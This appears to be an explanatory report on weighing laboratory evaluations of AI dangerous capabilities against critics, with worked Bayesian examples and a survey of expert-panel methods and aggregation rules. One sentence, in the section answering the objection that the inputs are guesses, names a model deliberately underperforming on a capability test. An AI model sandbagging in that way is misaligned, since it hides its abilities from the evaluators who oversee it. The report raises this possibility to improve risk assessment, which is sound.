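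Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that the laboratory is biased towards a clean result and an 80% chance that it has the expertise to test the model properly. By these rules, the laboratory would report "no dangerous capability" 92.5% of the time if the model lacked the capability and 32.5% of the time if the model had it, a ratio of about 2.8. If the same laboratory reported that its model had the capability, the ratio in favour of the capability would be 9, because a biased laboratory would never report that. In two studies, Young and de-Wit found that this model of source credibility predicted how people revise their beliefs after hearing from political sources.

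The same calculation applies to the critic. An analyst who wants to be noticed has a motive to find fault, so their statement that the laboratory's scoring was sound would deserve more weight than an accusation that it was flawed.

### How people combine argument and source

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people's judgements follow the multiplying pattern. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one speaker argued, for example, that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited one experiment or fifty, and had read about the evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better sources and more experiments both raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum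 of their separate effects.

In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink worked, before and after reading a strong, weaker or very weak argument for it. The argument came from a consumer watchdog or from the same kind of junk email. The source clearly affected how much beliefs changed only for the weaker argument, which relied on athletes' endorsements. For the strong argument, which gave ingredients and test results, the change in belief did not differ significantly between the two sources. This suggests that a good argument can partly make up for a bad source, though each combination had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

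In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017) told 146 Dutch participants how often an expert and each member of a group of laypeople were right, then asked how many laypeople it would take to outweigh the expert. In one scenario, a professor of retail marketing who was right 80% of the time faced road workers who were right 52.5% of the time. The ratio of right to wrong answers is 4 for the professor (0.8/0.2) and about 1.105 for each road worker, so it takes 14 road workers to match the professor if the road workers err independently. Across 25 combinations, the Bayesian answers explained 54% of the variation in participants' average answers. The fit was worst when the expert was right 99.99% of the time.

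Two independent analysts who are each right two times in three have a combined ratio of 4 (2 × 2), the same as the professor's. Two less accurate sources can therefore cancel out a more accurate one if both disagree with it.

Other experiments have found a similar fit. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) modelled an expert's knowledge and trustworthiness separately and found ratings broadly in line with the model. *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues) reports a good fit for witness testimony. But the researchers often made the sources' reliability obvious or stated it outright. These studies show that people can combine such information sensibly once they have it, but an assessor's main difficulty is that nobody supplies it.

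### Two kinds of objection

Philosophers call an objection undercutting if it removes support for a claim, and rebutting if it provides evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting objection moves the likelihood ratio of the original evidence towards 1, which moves the assessor's confidence back towards what it was without that evidence. A rebutting objection has its own likelihood ratio and can lower confidence well below that level.

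The analyst in the opening case raises both kinds of objection. The complaint that the laboratory counted refusals as failures is undercutting, because if it is right, the low score is weak evidence of what the model can do. The claim that the model beat the specialists on the questions it answered is rebutting, because it would be evidence that the capability exists. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the complaint was correct and the claim was false. An assessor should therefore give each its own probability instead of accepting or rejecting the whole post.

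### The scoring dispute in numbers

The assessor takes the undercutting objection first. If the scoring was sound, confidence that the model lacks the capability stays at 75%. If it was faulty, the report counts for nothing and confidence returns to 50%. Let *f* be the probability that the fault is real, judged after reading both the report and the criticism. Then

confidence = 0.75 × (1 − *f*) + 0.50 × *f* = 0.75 − 0.25*f*.

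Before checking anything, the assessor gives a famous critic a 70% chance of being right and an unknown critic 40%. That difference is generous to fame, since esteem only weakly predicted accuracy in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues. Even so, the assessor's confidence in the criticized claim falls to 57.5% if the critic is famous and 65% if the critic is unknown, a difference of only 7.5 percentage points.

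The assessor might next do a quick check of whether the published averages look more like those of a test with many refusals or one with many wrong answers. Suppose this check would support the unknown critic 60% of the time if the fault were real and 20% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 3. If it does support the critic, the odds that the fault is real rise from 2:3 to 2:1, so *f* becomes 67% and confidence falls to about 58%.

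Someone with access to the model's saved answers could do a stronger check by rerunning the scoring. This might confirm a real fault 95% of the time and wrongly report one 2% of the time, a ratio of 47.5. The table shows the result if the assessor goes straight to the rerun and it confirms the fault.

| Stage | Famous critic | Unknown critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| After the weak check supports the critic | 53.1% | 58.3% |
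| After the rerun confirms the fault | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| After the corrected score | 14.4% | 14.7% |

The critic's reputation changed the confidence estimate by 7.5 points before the rerun and by about half a point after it. Knowing the argument can make its source's reputation irrelevant, but here the reputation matters so little almost entirely because the rerun is a nearly conclusive check. If the rerun had found no fault, confidence would have returned to 72.3% with the famous critic and 74.2% with the unknown one.

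The last row involves the second kind of objection. Removing the refusals and comparing the model with the specialists on the same questions gives a corrected score, which is new evidence. Suppose that score is six times as likely if the model has the capability as if it lacks it. The odds that the model lacks the capability then fall from about 1 to 1 to about 1 to 6, which accounts for most of the total drop from 75%.

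### Which inputs matter

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others as they were, starting from the case of the unknown critic.

| Input and range tried | Before any check | After the rerun | After the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 51% | 15% |
| Starting confidence, 20% to 80% | 34% to 87% | 21% to 80% | 4% to 41% |
| Ratio of the laboratory's report, 1.5 to 10 | 56% to 75% | 50% to 51% | 14% to 15% |
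| Chance that the critic is right, 10% to 90% | 73% to 53% | 54% to 50% | 16% to 14% |
| Rerun's false alarm rate, 0.5% to 20% | 65% | 50% to 56% | 14% to 18% |
| Ratio of the corrected score, 2 to 20 | 65% | 51% | 34% to 5% |

At the start, the assessor's opinions of the critic and of the laboratory each move the result by about 20 points. After the rerun, neither moves it by more than about 4, even if the assessor had given the critic only a 10% chance of being right. By the end, the result depends mostly on the starting confidence and on how informative the corrected score is. Assessors who still disagree at that stage should discuss whether the test measures the capability at all, rather than the critic's credentials.

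The calculation also assumes that the fault, if real, makes the report worthless. A smaller fault might reduce the report's ratio only from 3 to 1.5. Confirming it would leave confidence at about 60%.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Masked reading guards against counting reputation twice, and the worked case shows how large that error can be. The full allowance for fame raises the critic's chance of being right from 40% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. But a name can also change how good the argument seems. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, in *The Force of the Argument Source*, found in a survey experiment that a speaker's partiality influenced how people judged the quality of political arguments. If the famous name has already raised the assessor's opinion of the argument to 70% and the assessor then applies the allowance as well, *f* reaches 89% and confidence falls to 52.7%.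 A weak check that supported the critic would have had almost the same effect, but nobody has made such a check.

Another error is to treat a refuted report as evidence for the opposite. In the worked case, even certainty that the scoring was faulty cannot take confidence below 50%. Yet in experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants believed a claim less after learning that an unreliable person, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, had made it. Belief fell by about 0.7 points out of 10 in one sample and 1.7 in another. That drop would be correct only if the person tended to say the opposite of the truth, and an ignorant person has no such tendency.

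An exception is that how a report came to be wrong can itself be evidence. Suppose the assessor thinks the laboratory was twice as likely to choose this scoring method if the honest result was alarming than if it wasn't. Learning of the choice then has a ratio of 2 in favour of the capability, and confidence that the capability is absent falls from 50% to 33%. Silence can also be evidence. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a reference letter that mentions only that a student is polite and punctual, which lowers the reader's opinion because a better student would have earned stronger praise. Similarly, if a laboratory could refute a critic in an afternoon with its own transcripts and doesn't, the assessor has some reason to think that it can't. These inferences need their own estimates, so the assessor shouldn't automatically count a refuted report against the claim it supported.

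The decimals in these tables show the arithmetic, but the inputs are too imprecise to justify reporting "57.5%". The critic's 70% is a judgement that could as easily have been 60% or 80%, which would change the result to 60% or 55% respectively, so the most precise answer an assessor can justify is "somewhere between 55% and 60%".

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A sceptic can fairly object that the inputs to this procedure are guesses, so the resulting probability is a guess too. No one has measured how often laboratories publish clean reports on dangerous models, and an assessor who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. A figure also looks more scientific than the hunch it came from, so people who would have questioned the hunch may accept the figure.

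The best reply is that an assessor who refuses to write the numbers down still has to decide how much to believe. They will give some weight to the laboratory's name and some to the critic's argument, but nobody will be able to see how much. If they give a range for each input, as in the table above, a colleague can find the estimate that most affects the result and dispute it. They may also find that a heated disagreement doesn't affect the result.

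Varying the inputs cannot reveal a possibility that the assessor left out. The worked case allows for faulty scoring but not for a model that deliberately underperformed, and no value of *f* would reveal that omission. If the assessor has chosen the ranges honestly and the probability still runs from 20% to 80%, they don't know the answer and should either say so or look for better evidence.

### When to pay for a check

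A check is worth doing only if at least one of its possible results would change what the assessor does. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $3 million and, if the model has the capability, releasing it without them would cause $10 million of harm on average. Skipping the safeguards makes sense only if the expected harm is below $3 million, which requires more than 70% confidence that the model lacks the capability. While the unknown critic's objection is unresolved, the assessor is 65% confident of this and so recommends the safeguards.

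The weak check would move confidence to 58% if it supported the critic and to 69% if it did not. Both are below 70%, so the recommendation would stay the same, and the check isn't worth making on its own, however little effort it takes. But two independent checks of this kind that both went against the critic would raise confidence to 71%, so a check that can't change the decision alone may still be worth making as the first of two.

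The rerun could change the decision by itself. There is a 61% chance that it finds no fault in the scoring, which would raise confidence to 74%. The assessor could then skip the safeguards at an expected harm of $2.58 million, a saving of $420,000. The assessor should therefore pay at most about $250,000 for the rerun, which is the saving multiplied by the 61% chance. With the famous critic, the rerun is less likely to find the scoring sound, so the limit falls to about $77,000. At this threshold, checking the unknown critic's claim is worth more than three times as much, though assessors may feel more pressure to investigate a famous critic's.

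Higher stakes can make the dispute irrelevant to the decision about safeguards. If the harm were $300 million, the assessor would need 99% confidence to skip them. The laboratory's report had brought confidence to only 75% before anyone criticised it, so the assessor should recommend the safeguards whoever is right about the scoring. The rerun might still be worth buying for a different decision. Suppose the assessor would oppose releasing the model if confidence fell below 20%. A finding that the scoring was faulty would leave confidence near 50%, but a corrected score that lowered it to 14% would lead the assessor to oppose release.

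## Running an expert panel in which lesser-known members are heard

Rerunning the scoring in the opening case would show whether the laboratory had counted refusals as failures, but not how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon. That likelihood also depends on who would try, what they already know and who might stop them. No test measures all of these factors, and few people know about all of them. An assessor who still needs a number can use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probability judgements from several experts and combining them. A good procedure limits how much the best-known member can sway the result.

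### When a panel is worth its cost

Panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete one model of how AI helps cyber attackers. Five experts working 80 hours each at $300 an hour would cost $120,000, not counting pay for the people running the panel.

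A panel, like any other check, is useful only if it can change the decision, and it is a poor substitute for measurement. To find out whether the laboratory counted refusals as failures, spending an afternoon reading the transcripts is better than asking five experts for their opinions. Adding panel members also helps little if they all rely on the same system card.

A panel is most useful for a major decision that depends on something nobody can measure in time, when the relevant knowledge is spread across several people. For smaller decisions, an assessor can email three suitable people separately and ask each for a numerical estimate and reasons before they hear from one another. This takes a few days and still keeps their first answers independent.

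### Who gets asked

Reputation first affects a panel when the organiser chooses whom to invite, and that choice can matter a great deal. In an earlier study of AI and malware, two panels of cybersecurity experts answered the same questions, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points.

In one of the largest panels on AI risk so far, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The organisers invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and published a form through which anyone could apply. The first two routes favour people whom the organisers or their contacts already know. The open form gives unknown people a chance,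 but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may also attract those who are most worried about AI.

Applicants needed either two years' experience in a relevant role (such as a job at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency) or three substantive research contributions. These contributions could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or well-circulated preprints with "evidence of community uptake". The uptake condition is a test of reputation, because it excludes a preprint with a sound argument if nobody has noticed it, even though peer-reviewed papers count without being noticed.

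This condition made little difference to who was on the final panel. Of the 272 members, 269 had the required experience, so at most three needed their publications to qualify. But these figures cover only the people who were accepted, so they can't show how many the rule turned away or discouraged from applying. More than thirty of the paper's 188 authors, most of whom served on the panel, list themselves as independent, so the panel was not limited to people with prestigious employers. The analyst in the opening case might have qualified through work experience, but probably not through a forum post.

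Organisers of AI risk panels have a practical reason not to screen by fame, because suitable people are scarce. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop of 22 experts considered specialists in fields such as biology hard to find, and those who also understand AI development even harder to find. Participants thought that meaningful estimates required both kinds of knowledge. If only a few dozen people in the world have both, an organiser needs to consider the lesser-known ones too.

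The workshop also discussed superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, as partial substitutes for specialists. It left open whether they could judge something as technical as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues instead had superforecasters question the specialists about their reasons.

An organiser can reduce the effect of reputation by listing the knowledge the question requires before listing any names. In the opening case, the panel would need someone who has scored such tests, someone who has taught bench work to beginners, someone who studies attackers and someone skilled at bringing out a model's full ability. The organiser can then ask candidates for short samples of relevant work and have a colleague judge the samples with the names removed.

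### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It keeps members anonymous to one another:

1. The organiser sends every member the same briefing and questions.
2. Each member answers alone, giving numbers and written reasons.
3. The organiser circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
4. Members revise their answers alone, and the group repeats the last two steps for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle.
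5. The organiser combines the final answers.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 members completed all of them. Members rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written comments without names.

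The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a scenario with "pragmatic" countermeasures, both fell to about 12%, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

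The threshold for "catastrophic" makes the probabilities easy to misread. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. At about $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two members with the same view of the future could therefore have given different answers because they had different harms in mind. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the members were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

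The members' comments show how anonymity can help someone with an unusual view. One member was surprised that so few others thought arts and recreation were highly exposed to toxic AI content, and cited a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots. The other members could read this evidence without knowing whether a professor or a newcomer had supplied it.

Anonymity hides who holds a view but not how many people hold it. A member who answered 30% and then sees a chart with everyone else near 1% may change their answer because they are outnumbered, not because they were given a convincing argument. Written rounds also make it hard to question someone closely. Anonymity can't undo the influence a famous member may have had on the others' opinions years before the panel began.

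### IDEA

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") modifies Delphi by adding open discussion. Members research the question and answer it privately. They then see the group's answers and discuss them, usually with a facilitator, before giving a second private answer. The organiser combines these second answers mathematically, usually as an unweighted average. The workshops in which peer esteem was a weak guide to accuracy followed much the same steps.

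For each quantity, a member answers a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the limits first makes people consider other outcomes before they settle on a number, which should reduce overconfidence. The fourth step lets the organiser compare cautious members with bold ones. Suppose someone gives a best guess of 10% and a range of 4% to 24%, with 60% confidence. To convert this to a 90% range, the organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 1% to 31%. The fourth step also requires a member who speaks with great assurance to state their confidence as a number, so the others can see whether it is higher than theirs.

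Murray and colleagues used IDEA to connect AI test scores to real-world risk. In a typical question, they asked members how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given test task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. They repeated such questions for about five levels of AI ability. One model of a cyberattack could contain tens of quantities, so members worked through the two rounds in their own time over several weeks.

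Every expert counted equally in the results, because each run of the simulation used one randomly chosen expert's answers for every step of the attack. On a panel of five, a lone dissenter's answers would therefore be used in about a fifth of the runs and would still show up as a separate group of outcomes. Averaging the experts' answers at each step might have described an attack that none of them believed in.

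To test whether one of their cybersecurity reviewers was reading critically, they also gave the reviewer twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but other organisers could easily copy the test.

### The Sheffield method

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which ends with a single answer that the whole group accepts. Members review a shared dossier of evidence and privately write down their judgements. These typically include a plausible range, a middle value, and the values they think the true figure has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers and leads a discussion of why they differ.

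The facilitator asks members what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Once the group agrees on an answer, the facilitator fits a probability curve to it, and members check whether the curve implies anything they would reject. A dissenter can keep their own opinion while agreeing that the observer would give it, say, a one-in-ten chance of being right.

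| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private | Private | Private |
| Discussion | In writing, without names | Open | Open, led by a facilitator |
| Final answer | Private answers, combined by the organiser | Private answers, combined by the organiser | One answer agreed by the group |
| How a prominent member can still dominate | By having shaped the others' views beforehand | By swaying the discussion | By swaying the discussion or holding out until others concede |

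Judging by how the three methods are designed, Delphi protects junior members best when some members employ, fund or supervise others, because nobody can tell who disagreed with a superior. IDEA is a sensible default for other panels. It allows close questioning, and a member who is out-argued by a more practised speaker can still write down the number they believe. Panels using the Sheffield method examine reasons most thoroughly but depend heavily on the facilitator, who has to notice when members stop arguing because they are deferring to someone rather than because they are persuaded.

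### Panels simulated by language models

Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with AI models. They gave five copies of the same model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and used another AI as the mediator. In the full procedure, the copies estimate separately, read an anonymous summary and estimate again.

In an accuracy test on three sets of cybersecurity tasks with known answers, the simulated panel had to estimate one AI agent's hidden success rate in a single round, using the other agents' results and descriptions. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. But the ranges the simulated experts gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set. Both models have since been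 superseded, and newer ones may do better.

The personas were a poor substitute for different people. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. Five personas on one model are therefore probably worth little more than one source, and their final agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

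An organiser could rehearse with a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before taking up any expert's time. The briefing for one question about ransomware stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question concerned the amount paid by those who pay, but in each simulated panel four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, $165,000, and the panel's median followed them. Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the personas' reasons. After they reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

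Reputation may affect a simulated panel's answers even though the panel has no famous member to defer to. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's estimates depend heavily on its training data. People write far more about well-known views than about an obscure analyst's objection, so the objection may appear rarely or never in that data. The workshop paper also warns of circularity, since the estimates come from the kind of system whose risks the panel is supposed to judge.

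### Expert 5

Organisers of earthquake studies had to deal with a lone dissenter decades before there were expert panels on AI. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Large earthquakes are rare there, so the estimates relied heavily on expert judgement. The laboratory asked one group of specialists where and how often earthquakes would occur, and a second, five-member group how strongly the ground would shake.

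One member of the second group, known in the study as Expert 5, chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. Livermore gave the five experts equal weight, so Expert 5's model raised the average hazard markedly. Analysts began to compare results with and without Expert 5. A parallel study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, found much lower average hazards for many of the same plants, although the two studies' medians were closer together. Regulators had two large studies by qualified people, and the results differed partly because of how Livermore had treated Expert 5.

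The commission, the US Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its main report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such studies differed mainly because of their procedures rather than technical disagreements.

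*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a shorter account by the same team, lists what went wrong in earlier studies. Experts spent too little time questioning one another face to face. Some advocated for their own models while also judging everyone's. Sponsors fixed the formula for combining answers in advance, and organisers treated unusual answers as a problem with the person ("outlier experts") instead of examining the technical case.

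### What the committee recommended

Budnitz and colleagues wanted the result to represent the "center, body, and range" of views that the informed technical community would hold if all of it had taken part. The panel is a sample of that community. Its members only have to agree on a fair picture of the community's disagreement, which is usually much easier than agreeing on the science.

Panel members weigh several models, while outside advocates defend particular ones. In the opening case, the laboratory's tester and the little-known analyst would both present their arguments and answer questions, but neither would sit on the panel. To make sure members understand a view before rejecting it, the facilitator asks them to explain it back to the person who holds it.

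A technical facilitator/integrator, usually a team of two or three people, runs the process and takes responsibility for the combined result. The integrator aims to weight the experts equally. Budnitz and colleagues consider equal weights justified only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent of one another or about equally dependent. The discussions are meant to create these conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments. If equal weights would still misrepresent the wider community, the integrator may give an expert less weight or, in carefully controlled circumstances, remove the expert. The integrator has to document and defend either decision.

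Budnitz and colleagues describe another past study, in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the damage scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a fifth of the total weight. But if the panel, including the dissenter, agrees that only one earthquake specialist in a hundred would hold such a view, the integrator can give it a weight of 1 in 100. Budnitz and colleagues count a view as an outlier only if it is far from everyone else's and its holder cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid.

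The 1-in-100 rule can be unfair to a dissenter who has found something new. If an analyst discovered a scoring error last week, hardly any specialists will agree yet, because hardly any have heard of it. Counting supporters would then measure how far the argument has spread. Budnitz and colleagues partly avoid this by counting only "informed" experts, who know the specific issue in depth. To apply that standard, an integrator should show the dissenter's evidence to some specialists outside the panel before asking how many of them agree.

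The commission's 2012 guidance reworded the goal as the centre, body and range of "technically defensible" interpretations. This suits a lone dissenter better, because a view with few supporters can still be defensible. It also makes the integrator's job harder, because the integrator has to decide which views meet that standard. An integrator impressed by famous names could apply it more strictly to lesser-known experts, which is a good reason to require written reasons and have outsiders review them.

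### What three averages do to a dissenter

Suppose five panel members estimate the probability that the laboratory's model could guide an untrained person through the bench work. Four say 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%, and the fifth, who is little known, says 30%. There are three common ways to combine their answers.

The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 7.2%. The median is the middle value, 2%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

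pooled odds = (0.0101 × 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0204 × 0.4286)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0283,

which is a probability of about 2.8%. If the organiser's rule is to require extra safeguards above 5%, the choice of average decides whether the laboratory needs them.

The next table changes only the fifth member's answer.

| Fifth member's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth member | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
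| 3% | 1.8% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 19.2% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 0.001% | 1.2% | 1% | 0.3% |

The median counts the dissenter as one more person on the high side and ignores how high their answer is. That protects the panel from a wild exaggeration, but it also keeps someone with decisive evidence from having much effect. The mean gives a high dissenter a lot of influence and a low one very little. The geometric mean softens the effect of the dissenter's 30% but reacts strongly to someone who is nearly certain that the risk is absent. If one member answers exactly zero, the pooled result is zero whatever the others say, which in AI safety could give a veto to an overconfident member who dismisses the danger.

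Each rule can be read as implying a probability that the dissenter is right, chosen without looking at what the dissenter said. Suppose the true probability is 30% if the dissenter's reasoning is sound and 1.5%, the average of the other four, if it is not. The mean of 7.2% is then correct if there is a 20% chance that the dissenter is right. The geometric mean of 2.8% implies a chance of about 4%, and the median of 2% implies a chance of just under 2%. Giving the dissenter a weight of 1 in 100 produces a result of 1.8% and implies a chance of 1%.

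The mean makes sense if exactly one of the five members is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the organiser combines the estimates. If all five members learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, that result is 7.8%, while the mean gives 14.7% if they update first and 18.9% if the organiser combines first. The median is useful when some answers may be typing errors or misunderstandings. An organiser can also give more weight to members who have done well on test questions. Which of these arguments applies depends on why the fifth member disagrees.

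### Asking for the reasons first

The organiser should therefore find out why the dissenter disagrees before combining the estimates. The dissenter writes down the reasons, and another member restates them until the dissenter accepts the restatement. The group then looks for what the two sides disagree about, which may be the meaning of the question, the data or a step in the reasoning. The other four should explain their answers too. If all of them took their low figures from the laboratory's system card, the panel has one source on each side rather than four against one. Everyone then estimates again in private.

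Suppose the fifth member misread the question, and thought it covered any useful help rather than guidance through the whole procedure. They change their answer from 30% to 2%, and the mean falls to 1.6%. Using the median to discount the 30% was correct, but only by luck, because it would have discounted that answer even if the member had been right.

In another version, the fifth member knows that the laboratory counted refusals as failures and shows the others the transcripts. The answers become 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The mean is now 17%, the median 15% and the geometric mean of odds about 16%. The choice of rule now hardly matters, and all three results are far higher than any rule gave before. If the panel had only combined its first answers, the others would not have learned the most important information any member had.

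Members sometimes fully understand one another and still disagree, perhaps about whether a novice could recover from a failed step without an expert nearby. The organiser can then put that point to the panel as a separate question. If the members think there is a 10% chance that the dissenter is right about it, the combined probability is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1.5%, or about 4.4%. The 10% is still a judgement, but it concerns a point that the members have discussed and that a later experiment with novices could test.

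An organiser who sees the answers before choosing a rule for combining them can pick whichever type of average gives the result they want. To prevent this, the organiser can commit in advance to a procedure for questioning anyone whose answer is far from the rest, whether it is high or low and however well known the person is. The organiser can also name a default rule, explain any departure from it in writing, and publish every individual answer so that readers can apply a different rule.

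## Giving panel members different weights

If panel members still disagree after explaining their reasons, a simple average counts their answers equally, even those from members who are usually wrong. The organiser can instead weight the answers by members' ratings of their own expertise, their citations, or their scores on seed questions. Seed questions are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn.

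Suppose two specialists estimate the chance that the laboratory's model in the opening case could guide an untrained person through the bench work. A famous specialist says 2% and an unknown one says 30%.

| Basis for the weights | What the organiser knows | Famous expert's weight | Unknown expert's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nothing | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Self-rated expertise | They rate themselves 9 and 6 out of 10 | 60% | 40% | 13.2% |
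| Citations | 540 papers cite one, 60 cite the other | 90% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Seed questions | The scores worked out below | 1% | 99% | 29.7% |

If the organiser requires extra safeguards above 5%, the laboratory escapes them only under citation weights.

Little evidence supports weighting experts by their self-ratings. In workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, self-ratings closely matched peer esteem, which is itself a weak guide to accuracy. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues examined a related measure, the width of the ranges people gave, in a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence. Among the 53 people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on self-ratings, peer ratings or citations.

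### How the classical model scores an expert

The best-known way to weight by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk studies. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes it in detail. It has five steps:

1. For every question, each expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, an even chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
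2. On the seed questions, the organiser counts how many true values fall into each of the four bins that these numbers create.
3. The organiser turns the counts into a score for statistical accuracy, and the widths of the expert's ranges into a score for information.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The organiser scales the weights to add up to 1.
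5. The organiser uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions that matter.

Cooke's description uses five quantiles. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the accuracy score for three. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true values in each bin, and *p* the share that a perfectly calibrated expert would expect there, which is (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser calculates

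2*N* × Σ *s* · ln(*s*/*p*),

adding up the four bins. The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert, it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins, because the shares must add up to 1). The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

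To measure information, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's answers and the true value, then widens it a little. The score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over this interval. It is Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*), averaged over the questions, where *q* is the share of the interval's width in each bin. If an expert's 90% range is centred in the interval and the median is centred in the range, a range covering about 24% of the interval scores about 1.0, and one covering about 13% scores about 1.5.

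The weights of 1% and 99% come from 20 seed questions with these results:

| | Perfectly calibrated | Famous expert | Unknown expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chi-square statistic | 0 | 12.4 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy (p-value) | 1 | 0.006 | 0.83 |
| Information | | 1.5 | 1.0 |
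| Accuracy × information | | 0.009 | 0.83 |
| Weight | | 1% | 99% |

The famous expert was 90% sure of each range, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside. The narrower ranges give the famous expert a higher information score, but it is far below the roughly 138 needed to match the unknown expert's weight. Cooke designed the model this way so that experts could not make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise. In real panels, information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

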